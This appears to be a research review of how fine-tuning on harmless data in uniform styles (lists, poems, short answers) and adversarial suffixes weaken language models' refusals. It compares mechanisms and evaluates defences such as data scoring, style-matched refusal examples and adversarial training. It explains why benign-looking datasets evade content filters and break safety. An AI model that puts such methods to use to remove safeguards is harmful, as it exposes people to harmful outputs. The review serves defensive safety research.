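Every kind of training raised the ASR. The increase was sharpest when the training and test styles matched, so a model trained on requests for poems became most vulnerable to harmful requests for poems. The same was true of news stories and legal documents. It made little difference whether the style phrase came first or last. The ASR rose less when half the styled examples were replaced with unstyled ones, but this may be because there were fewer styled examples.

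They then checked whether the model was reacting to particular words. A model trained on "Create a list to" also became more vulnerable to harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The effect was much smaller when the requests shared only the word "Create". The model had evidently learned something closer to the meaning of the request than to its wording.

In a larger version of the experiment, the team trained three models on 10,000 examples per style and tested them on harmful requests in the same style. The table shows the change in ASR in percentage points.

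| Style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

Training on poems weakened refusals more than training on lists did on all three models. *Unleashing the Unseen* reported what looks like the opposite result, but it tested plain requests, while the requests here ask for the style. A model that has learned to write a poem when asked for one is unlikely to write one when asked how to pick a lock. The fall for Shakespearean English on Qwen is not very surprising, because Qwen already answered at least half of those requests before training.

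In the smaller experiment, however, training on lists caused the largest overall rise in ASR, including on requests in other styles. The rise on other styles might come from a general habit of starting to explain things in steps, since a link between the words "create a list" and compliance can't account for it.

### Harmless examples that do unusual damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) had noticed the problem with lists before either of these studies. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, they searched ordinary datasets for the harmless examples most likely to weaken safety, looking for those that resembled harmful examples, and not safe ones, inside the model. The selected examples were often lists, bullet points or maths questions. Nobody had deliberately added a style to that data, so it is harder to suspect that the experimenters built in the effect they wanted to find.

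In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the comparison with harmful data and looked for outliers, examples with an unusually strong effect on the model's training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time. GPT-4 then scored the model's replies to 330 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
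| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 chosen by He and colleagues' method | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The selected harmless examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which raised the model's score from 1.18 without fine-tuning to 3.55. Outliers chosen with Llama-2-7B also weakened several other models, so the property that makes them damaging isn't specific to one model, much as non-robust features in images affect separately trained classifiers.

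Over 90% of the outliers that the team's first method picked had very short answers, and random examples with very short answers also broke refusals. Guan and colleagues explain this by saying that safety training is shallow. When an answer is only a few tokens long, all of the fine-tuning acts on the opening, where the refusal would have been. The resulting models were of little use to an attacker because they answered harmful requests in a word or two. A corrected method that favoured longer answers produced the scores in the table.

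Short answers, numbered lists and sums don't share a format, but all three tend to start with the answer itself rather than a refusal such as "I cannot". This is only a guess about He and colleagues' maths examples, since a worked solution can open in many ways.

### Drift from any fine-tuning

A simpler explanation is that safety training is fragile and almost any further training disturbs it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this against the idea that a few bad examples push the weights in a direction that undoes safety training. If that idea is right, leaving those examples out should protect the model. The team ranked Alpaca examples by how much they conflict with safety training, using He and colleagues' method and then Guan and colleagues'. They then trained the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions with extra safety training on the 100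 least conflicting examples.

| Starting model | ASR before | 100 random | 100 least conflicting, He | 100 least conflicting, Guan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing the gentlest examples usually helped a bit, but the models still answered more than half of the harmful requests. So conflicting examples can weaken refusals further, but fine-tuning can weaken them without such examples.

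These numbers are hard to reconcile with the previous table, in which 100 random Alpaca examples had no effect on Llama-2's safety. The models differ, and so does the severity of the training. In Guo and colleagues' main experiment, 100 examples lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples it fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The team describes the general damage as comparatively mild, which is fair for some of their other tests but not for this one. Training that damages a model's general knowledge this much could easily remove its refusals too.

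The LoRA results are better evidence for drift. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and limits how the weights can change, and Microsoft says it uses this form. With LoRA, 100 examples left the standard Llama model's ASR at 2.4%. After 5,000 examples the ASR was 44.8%, while the MMLU score had dropped by only about three points. Ordinary data can evidently erode refusals in a model that keeps most of its general ability, though this took far more data. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same training raised the ASR by less than two points, from 7.3% to 9.1%.

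Even among ordinary datasets, the content matters a lot, and more training doesn't always weaken refusals more. Xiao and colleagues also trained their three models on two complete public datasets. Dolly, with 15,000 examples, raised the ASR by 29.5 to 41.6 points. Alpaca, with 52,000, raised it by 17.8 points on Qwen and 4.8 on Llama, and did not change it on Gemma. One possible reason for Alpaca's smaller effect is that GPT-4o wrote replies for this version of the dataset, and some of them may have been refusals.

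### Whether the refusal signal survives

Guo and colleagues believe that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact but disrupts the last step, turning that recognition into a refusal. They decoded the model's internal state after each layer as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of typical refusal and compliance words. In the safety-trained model, refusal words scored higher in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and higher.

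This is what one would expect if a new habit outcompetes refusal without erasing it. The team's other evidence is weaker. They copied the final-layer state at the start of the reply from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words. But the model computes its first word directly from that state, so the copy had to restore nearly all of the preference. They also started the fine-tuned models' replies with an apology, and the ASR fell from 59.6% to 2.1% on one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% on another. However, Qi and colleagues showed that a forced apology also works on base models with no safety training, so the drop isn't evidence that safety training survived fine-tuning.

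The team also measured how strongly small changes to the weights would affect the probability of a refusal. In one part of the final layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with about 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. The loss of refusals may itself explain some of that rise. If a token has probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1-p$, which is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.9 when $p$ is 0.1. A model that has stopped refusing will therefore look more sensitive by this measure, whatever made it stop. However, sensitivity fell in the middle layers, so this can't be the full explanation.

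### Learning to answer instead of refusing

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the danger of fine-tuning depends on how the training data change the model's behavior. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If the training data pair such prompts with helpful answers, the model learns to answer prompts it used to refuse, and it may start answering harmful ones too. Training on harmful examples teaches the same shift from refusing to answering, but with different prompts.

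To find out when fine-tuning on harmless prompts weakens refusals of harmful ones, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give ordinary helpful answers to harmless prompts with added keywords that had made it refuse. With the keywords scattered through the prompt, the model refused 91% of the prompts before training, and its attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench afterwards was 0.69. With the same keywords in a fixed position, it refused 94% before training, but the ASR afterwards was only 0.05.

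The two models had almost the same number of refusals to unlearn. The team's explanation is that a model can learn to ignore whatever appears in a fixed position and leave its refusals otherwise unchanged. It can't do this when the keywords are scattered, so it has to become less inclined to refuse in general. Each result comes from a single training run, and the ASR counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but neither problem is likely to produce a fourteenfold difference.

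The shortcut idea applies to styles too. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the style phrase was always in the same position, and the damage was largest on requests in that style. The model may have learned a narrow rule about requests for poems and kept most of its caution elsewhere. But training on varied wording did the least damage overall, which would be unexpected under the shortcut idea if variety were all that mattered. This may be because the model had few refusals to unlearn on those prompts.

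### What separates the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions about which data should be dangerous.

| Explanation | Damage should depend on | Damage should be largest on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A learned link between a style and compliance | How uniform the style is | Requests in that style |
| General drift | How much the training changes the weights | No particular style |
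| Replacing refusals with answers | How often the model refused the training prompts | Requests the model used to refuse |

The Structure results on GPT-4o count against the last two explanations. The same number of random Alpaca examples did almost nothing, which rules out drift as the main cause. Replacing refusals can't be the main cause either, because the Structure prompts are ordinary Alpaca prompts, which chat models rarely refuse. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 3.0% of a sample of such prompts. The examples selected by He and colleagues also count against this explanation. The model refused only 2% of them before training, yet in Wang and colleagues' tests they did more damage than ordinary data on most of the benchmarks.

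The remaining explanation is a link between style and compliance, which could take two forms. First, the model might have learned that prompts asking for lists are safe to answer. This fits Xiao and colleagues' results, in which the prompts asked for the style. It doesn't fit the Structure data, whose prompts didn't ask for lists and so gave the model no cue to associate with safety. Those results are better explained by the second form, shown in the example with the logits, in which the model learns to open every reply in the same way and that opening displaces the refusal.

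A result from Xiao and colleagues supports this for their data as well. They tested a method from Qi and colleagues that limits how far fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a reply. With this limit, Llama's ASR rose by less than one point for every style, compared with 13 to 57 points without it. The models still learned the styles to a useful degree. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from changes to the first few tokens. Gemma with Shakespearean English was an exception: its ASR rose by 26.7 points with the limit and 16.0 without it.

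The published examples from *Unleashing the Unseen* are partly consistent with this. All five Structure replies begin with the number 1, and four of the five BASIC replies begin with "Here are" or "Here's", which is nearly the opening that GCG searches for. But the repetitive replies begin in several different ways, and fine-tuning on them broke refusals about as well. Five examples from each dataset are too few to settle the matter, but counting the opening words in the full datasets would be quick.

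Drift and refusal replacement are still real effects. Drift probably accounts for much of the 20.2% that ordinary data produced on Llama2, and refusal replacement best explains the keyword test. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data could run into all three effects at once.

### A style in the weights and a style in a suffix

Optimising a suffix and fine-tuning on a style use similar loss functions, and both have to find what a set of harmless replies have in common. The suffix and the fine-tuned style may therefore be two forms of the same thing. On Llama2, the results can be compared style by style using embedding suffixes.

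| Style | ASR with suffix | ASR after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poem | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Structure | 99.4% | 80.4% |
| Repetition | about 90% | 89.0% |
| BASIC | about 90% | 52.3% |

Something about the replies themselves may decide the outcome, since Poem fails both ways and Structure succeeds both ways. BASIC fits this explanation less well, especially as ordinary data alone brought the ASR to 20.2%. With four styles and one model, the agreement could also be due to chance.

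Suffixes and fine-tuning must work through at least partly different routes inside the model. A GCG suffix works by adding large contributions to the attention output at the chat template tokens, and it fails when researchers block that path. A fine-tuned model receives the harmful request without a suffix to draw attention away from it, so the changed weights have to produce the new opening from the request and the template alone. "Dominant feature" therefore has a slightly different meaning after fine-tuning, because the feature isn't in the prompt and outweighs the model's earlier tendency to refuse, rather than the rest of the prompt as a suffix does.

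The two routes may still change the model's state in the same way before the first word of the reply. Both could push the state at the last template token away from the refusal direction, or both could leave the state unchanged along that direction and make the reply more likely to start with "1" than with "I". The closest existing evidence is a small test by Iwahana and colleagues, in which a GCG suffix and a trained trigger changed the model's state in different ways even when the answers matched. But their triggers came from training the model to answer harmful requests rather than to write lists.

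No study discussed here has compared a fine-tuned style with a suffix for the same style inside one model. The Structure dataset would make this fairly easy. An experimenter could record Llama2's state at the last template token for the same harmful requests under three conditions: the original model alone, the original model with the Structure suffix, and the fine-tuned model without the suffix. If the suffix and the fine-tuning shifted the state in similar directions, and subtracting the shift caused by one restored refusals under the other, it would be reasonable to say they share a mechanism from that point in the computation onward. The experiment would also need harmless prompts as a control, since some of the similarity could come from the shared first token.

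## Tests of data-based defences

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can screen their data for harmful content, but numbered answers to harmless questions contain none. Training on the Structure dataset broke the refusals of five models even though GPT-4 had filtered the data. If harmless features can dominate, a defender has to judge training examples by their effect on the model, or add examples that counteract the feature. An attacker can also introduce a feature through a suffix after training has finished. To defend against this, researchers have trained models on the attacks themselves.

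### What content filters catch

Content filters do find some damaging examples in ordinary datasets. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the safety classifier Llama Guard to rank the examples in Alpaca and Dolly from least to most safe. They fine-tuned three open models on the 1,000 least safe examples, the 1,000 safest, or random samples of 1,000. The table gives the models' ASR afterwards on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests.

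| Model | Dataset | Random | Rated least safe | Rated safest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | Alpaca | 36.8% | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama3-8B | Dolly | 37.0% | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Alpaca | 26.3% | 40.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Dolly | 21.5% | 40.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 26.3% | 44.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 26.8% | 80.0% | 51.0% |

The examples that Llama Guard rated least safe always did more damage than random ones. On Dolly, the examples it rated safest did too, so a customer who kept only those would have ended up with a less safe model than if they had picked examples at random.

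Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, got better results with a reward model, which scores how safe a reply is. Training on the 20% of examples it scored as riskiest gave an ASR 43.8 percentage points higher than training on the safest 20%, averaged over three models and the same two datasets. One reason may be that these datasets aren't entirely harmless. One of the Dolly examples that DataShield ranks as most dangerous tells a child how to fake a fever and skip school.

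None of this would help much with the Structure dataset. All its replies are about equally harmless, so a content score would barely distinguish them.

### Scoring examples by their effect

DataShield tries to measure how far an example would push the model towards complying. The researchers took 100 harmful prompts, each with one harmful answer and one refusal, and recorded the model's activations while it processed the replies. At every layer, they subtracted the average activation for the refusals from the average for the answers to get a compliance direction. They then chose the layer where answers and refusals separate most cleanly along that direction and called it the safety-critical layer. It was layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5.

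Each training example then gets a compliance shift score. With $y'$ for the reply in the training data, $y$ for the reply the model would have written itself, $h$ for the average activation over a reply's tokens at the chosen layer, and $\hat v$ for the compliance direction scaled to length one, the score is

$$\mathrm{CSS} = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big)\cdot \hat v$$

Suppose activations have two dimensions and $\hat v$ is (0, 1). If the model's own reply has an average activation of (3, 1) and the training reply has (2, 4), the score is 4 − 1 = 3, because only the difference along the second dimension counts. An example scores high if its training reply looks more like compliance with a harmful request than the model's own reply does, even when the topic is harmless.

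Generating the model's own reply to every prompt would be slow, so the method uses the activation at the last token of the prompt instead. To check this shortcut, Zhang and colleagues compared average scores for whole sets of replies with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the replies were. The correlation was above 0.9 on all three models. But the sets consisted of acceptances and refusals, some of them stock phrases, so the check mainly shows that the score separates answers from refusals. In a normal fine-tuning dataset, nearly every reply is an answer, so the score has to rank answers against each other.

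The main test is therefore more informative. The team sampled 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the 20% with the highest scores and fine-tuned on the rest. They then used Llama Guard to judge the replies to DirectHarm4.

| Model | Dataset | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR, all examples | ASR, riskiest 20% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
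| Llama3-8B | Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

Filtering helped every time, and on Alpaca it nearly restored Llama3's original safety. Models trained on the filtered Dolly data still answered about half of the harmful requests. GradSafe, an older filter that the team also tested, removed the same number of examples but lowered the ASR by six points at most, so the improvement isn't just the result of training on less data. The last row may be unreliable, because the unfiltered Qwen2.5 results on Dolly match those given for a rival filter on Llama3 on all three benchmarks. At least one of those rows is probably a copying error.

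The team didn't measure how useful the filtered models were, but there is reason to expect them to be worse at some tasks. The high-scoring Dolly examples were disproportionately brainstorming and open-ended questions with long answers, while the low-scoring ones were mostly classification and extracting facts from a passage. A customer who wants a model that is good at brainstorming would therefore lose some of the data that teaches it. Filtering 10,000 examples takes only half an hour on one graphics card.

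Wang and colleagues' score, which they call SQSD, looks at the model's weights instead of its activations. They trained a model on harmful answers and recorded how its weights changed, which gave them a danger direction. Training the model to prefer safe replies gave a safety direction. For an example $z$, they computed the change $\Delta W_m(z)$ that a single training step on it would make to each weight matrix $m$, and compared that change with both directions:

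$$\mathrm{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\ \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

The score is high when the step points more towards the danger direction than towards the safety direction. Dividing by the step's length makes the score depend only on direction. Without this division, very short replies dominated the top of the ranking because they produce large gradients, and the ranking no longer predicted damage.

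To test the score, the team split the ranked examples into five groups of 1,000 and fine-tuned a separate model on each. They measured the ASR on CategoricalHarmfulQA, another set of harmful questions, again with Llama Guard as the judge. These are the results for one of the two danger directions they tried:

| Model | Dataset | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
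| Qwen3-8B | Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama2-7B | Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama2-7B | Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

With both danger directions counted, the ASR fell at every step from the riskiest group to the safest in 10 of 12 cases. With the reward model, this happened in only one case out of six, although the average gap between the two extremes was nearly as large (43.8 points, against 49.9 for SQSD). SQSD scores computed with Qwen3-8B also predicted which Dolly examples would damage the 32-billion-parameter version, where the ASR was 28.9% for the riskiest group and 2.0% for the safest. A provider could therefore score data with a small model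 before training a large one.

The regular pattern is partly a result of tuning. SQSD has to start from a version of the model that is sensitive to the two directions, and the team normally chose the most sensitive one. In 3 of the 12 cases, they chose another because the scores from that version didn't predict the damage consistently. A defender who has not yet trained on the data couldn't make that switch.

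Wang and colleagues tested a ranking, not a filter. They didn't measure usefulness or compare the ASR before and after removing a share of a dataset. The table suggests that a filter would have to remove a lot of data in some cases, since even the middle group gave an ASR of 37.5% for Llama3.1 on Dolly.

Both scores work best when a minority of examples causes most of the damage. In the Structure dataset, all thousand replies are numbered lists, so if the worst 200 were removed, training on the other 800 would still instil the same habit. A provider could instead reject any dataset whose average score was too high, and DataShield might well flag numbered lists, since harmful answers often consist of steps. Nobody has tested either score on a dataset with a uniform style.

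### Adding refusals that match the style

Adding data avoids this problem, because the defender doesn't have to find the dangerous examples. Xiao and colleagues, whose fine-tuning experiments showed that a model trained on one style becomes most vulnerable to harmful requests in that style, built a defence on this finding. They call it SafeStyle, and it works as follows:

1. Start from an existing collection of harmful instructions paired with refusals, and take 50 of them.
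2. Find the style phrases in the fine-tuning data. If every prompt asks for a poem, this is trivial. For a mixed dataset, GPT-4o extracts the phrases, and the method samples ten word pairs from them according to how common they are.
3. Reword the 50 safety examples to include those phrases, so that a harmful instruction might now ask for a poem. The reply is still a refusal.
4. Mix the 50 examples into the fine-tuning data and train as usual.

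The rewording matters if the model has learned to associate a style with compliance. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 harmless requests for poems with helpful replies, and 50 plainly worded harmful requests with refusals. A model could fit all of these examples with the rule "refuse harmful requests unless they ask for a poem". Only harmful requests for poems paired with refusals would contradict that rule.

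The team compared SafeStyle with five other defences. One added safety examples in their original wording, and another paraphrased them to resemble the fine-tuning data. The other three added a safety instruction when the model was in use, froze the layers thought to matter for safety, or limited changes to the first few tokens of the reply, using Qi and colleagues' method. The team tested each defence in their larger fine-tuning experiment, which used three models and 10,000 examples in each of six styles. For original and matched wording, the table gives the percentage-point change in ASR, relative to before fine-tuning, on harmful requests in the training style.

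| Style | Qwen2.5-3B, original | Qwen2.5-3B, matched | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, matched | Gemma-3-12B, original | Gemma-3-12B, matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List | +4.4 | −0.7 | −3.2 | −3.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Poem | +8.0 | −5.2 | +16.6 | −1.5 | +19.4 | −0.6 |
| News story | +22.6 | −6.0 | +4.5 | −8.2 | −6.7 | −14.1 |
| Legal document | +44.5 | −6.4 | +9.6 | −8.6 | +5.8 | −4.7 |
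| Shakespearean English | −13.7 | −50.5 | −6.9 | −34.0 | +11.2 | −10.5 |
| Code | +3.7 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −8.4 | +0.9 | −3.0 |

With matched examples, all 18 models ended up at least slightly safer on these requests than before fine-tuning. Matching made the most difference for legal documents on Qwen, where refusals in their original wording left a rise of 44.5 points. It made almost no difference for lists on Llama. This doesn't quite fit the account above, since countering a learned link between lists and compliance should also have required matched refusals. Perhaps training on lists mostly changes how the model opens its replies in general, and any refusal counteracts that.

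The six styles were artificial, so the team also tested the defences on the full Dolly and Alpaca datasets. On Dolly, the ASR rose steeply without a defence but fell by 1.9, 4.5 and 5.8 points on the three models with SafeStyle. Refusals in their original wording did nearly as well, with falls of 1.0, 3.7 and 5.2 points. Matching the style mattered more on Alpaca, at least for Qwen, where the ASR rose by 4.0 points with the original wording and fell by 1.8 with SafeStyle. When a dataset mixes many styles, most of the benefit seems to come from including any refusals at all.

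SafeStyle had the best safety result in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and data, and the safety instruction did slightly better on Gemma trained on code. Freezing layers did little on Qwen and Gemma. The limit on the first few tokens needs no safety data or knowledge of the style, but the models learned the style less well with it. For Qwen trained on legal documents, the score for replies in the style rose by 11.5 points with this limit, 29.7 with SafeStyle and 29.1 with no defence.

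SafeStyle usually reduced usefulness only slightly. Its average rank on usefulness was 3.8 out of 7, close to the 3.5 for training with no defence. The worst case was Shakespearean English on Qwen, where the gain in quality fell from 12.2 points to 6.5. These scores come from ordinary requests, though, so they don't measure whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

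Fifty examples are enough, even though they make up only 0.5% of the data in the style experiments and about 0.1% with Alpaca. This is probably because the other examples contain no harmful requests and weaken refusals only as a side effect, while the 50 directly train the model on how to respond to harmful requests. In a separate test with lists, adding more safety examples lowered the ASR further but made the model slightly worse at the style, so the team settled on 50.

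The defender needs to know which styles are present. This is easy when the prompts ask for a style, but the Structure prompts don't ask for lists, so SafeStyle would have no such request to copy into the refusal examples. SafeStyle might still work, because 50 plain harmful requests with refusals would counter the habit of starting every reply with the number 1. It is less clear what a defender could do about a feature that people can't recognise.

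Attackers can also use styles that the defender didn't expect. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Llama on legal documents and measuring the ASR on harmful requests in their original wording. The ASR rose by 52.3 points without a defence, and fell by 0.9 points with SafeStyle and by 0.5 with unmatched refusals. So a defender's refusals need to match the style of the training data, but not every style an attacker might try.

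### Training on suffixes

SafeStyle protects a model from its own fine-tuning data. The most direct defence against suffixes is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to refuse anyway. This would work poorly if every suffix carried its own unrelated feature, because training on some suffixes would not protect the model against the others.

In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five open models to refuse harmful requests followed by GCG suffixes. They also trained the models on ordinary instructions to keep them useful. They then attacked the models with suffixes of up to 120 tokens from five search methods. Training on suffixes of only 20 tokens lowered the ASR by at least 30% in every case.

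Their explanation for why short suffixes are enough comes from a simplified model, a one-layer transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. An attacker can alter $M_{\text{test}}$ of the examples, and training used attacks that altered $M_{\text{train}}$. They proved an upper bound on the error whose length-dependent term grows with

$$\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4} = \left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4$$

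If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the defender only has to double the length used in training to keep this term constant. Regression is very different from chat, but the ratio in brackets also had a correlation above 0.7 with the ASR of GCG on all five real models tested.

The defence generalised well but unevenly to other search methods. The ASR fell to nearly zero in most cases for AmpleGCG, which trains a model to generate suffixes, and for one version of AutoDAN. BEAST and GCQ succeeded more often on some models. The team suggests that training on one kind of attack may not prepare a model for others, and that developers should combine several kinds.

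They also tried two attacks that use no suffix. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, stopped working altogether against models trained on 20-token suffixes. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, still worked, but its ASR fell from 84% to 42% on Vicuna-7B and from 71% to 25% on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on longer suffixes did not consistently lower it further.

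Training took 12 to 14 hours per model with 20-token suffixes and about 20 hours with 50-token ones. The trained models answered ordinary requests worse than before, though their answers were still roughly as good as those of Davinci003, an old OpenAI model and a weak baseline.

Developers don't need real suffixes to train a defence. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on 100 harmful requests in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) shifts the embedding vectors of a harmful prompt in whatever direction makes the model comply, then trains the model to refuse. Latent adversarial training (LAT) similarly shifts activations inside the model. MixAT-GCG combines shifted vectors with GCG strings. Circuit breakers, which isn't adversarial training in the same sense, scrambles the model's internal representations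 of harmful content.

Hu and colleagues' own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given the opening of a harmful answer, it writes prompts that might have led to it. DAT keeps the most effective of these prompts, shifts their vectors as CAT does, and trains the model to refuse them. The same technique also works as an attack, called Inpainting, whose prompts are much closer to natural language than GCG's. These are the results for Llama3-8B:

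| Training | GCG | PAIR | Inpainting | Compliance on XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 30% | 98% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 92% | 67.2% |
| MixAT-GCG | 4% | 3% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 46.4% |

CAT uses no GCG strings in training, yet it reduced GCG's success rate from 39% to 4%, as much as the method that did use them. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rate fell from 92% to 9%. This suggests that the suffixes have something in common, such as the push away from the refusal direction, and that training makes this harder to produce. The result would be surprising if suffixes worked through many unrelated features.

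In the Inpainting column, every method except DAT left the model answering at least 77% of the requests. DAT did much better, but it trained on prompts from the same technique as the attack, so the test closely resembles its training. Against GCG, DAT was slightly worse than CAT. When the team trained a model on the diffusion prompts without shifting their vectors, GCG succeeded 20% of the time. Varied natural prompts and worst-case shifts in the vectors seem to protect against different things.

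As the last column shows, every kind of adversarial training reduced compliance with XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding requests by about 20 percentage points. Circuit breakers appears to avoid this drop, but its training data included XSTest. Scores on MMLU fell by less than three points, so the models' general knowledge was largely unchanged.

As with newer models, a low ASR for GCG may only mean that working suffixes have become harder to find. Running Zhao and colleagues' extraction method on a model trained with CAT would test this. If a suffix fitted to harmless lists still overcame the model's refusals, adversarial training would have blocked the usual search without removing the weakness.

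### Are existing defences "likely inadequate"?

*Unleashing the Unseen* infers from its three experiments that existing defences against jailbreaks are "likely inadequate", because a model may contain many harmless features that an attacker could amplify. None of the experiments tested a defence.

It was right about content filters, which can miss data that makes a model less safe. GPT-4's filter let through data that removed most of GPT-4o's refusals, and the Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated safest damaged safety more than random ones did. Filters that score an example's effect do better, but DataShield still left attack success rates of 47% to 60% on Dolly. Adversarial training fails against natural-language attacks that it didn't cover.

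The argument from the number of features, that a defender must deal with harmless features one at a time and will never finish, has held up less well. Fifty refusals protected models from training data in many styles at once, and training on shifted vectors protected them from most GCG suffixes. The success of such defences seems to depend on whether the features act through a common route. If most of them work by displacing the first words of a refusal or pushing the model away from the refusal direction, a defence can target that route without a list of features. However, all of these tests used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the attackers mostly used standard methods that they hadn't adapted to the defence.

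The prediction is also correct in a more practical sense, because no defence discussed here protects against both fine-tuning that weakens safety and suffixes supplied at run time. SafeStyle and the data filters aim to keep a model about as safe after fine-tuning as it was before. But the Structure suffix worked on Llama2 as released, so clean fine-tuning data would not have removed that weakness. Defending against a suffix supplied at run time requires changing the model's original training or intervening while the model is running, such as by suppressing the largest attention contributions, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did.

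It is equally uncertain whether training a model to resist suffixes would protect it when a customer later fine-tunes it on, for example, a thousand numbered lists. The refusals it learned under attack might survive, or they might be as easy to displace as ordinary ones. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their hardened models.
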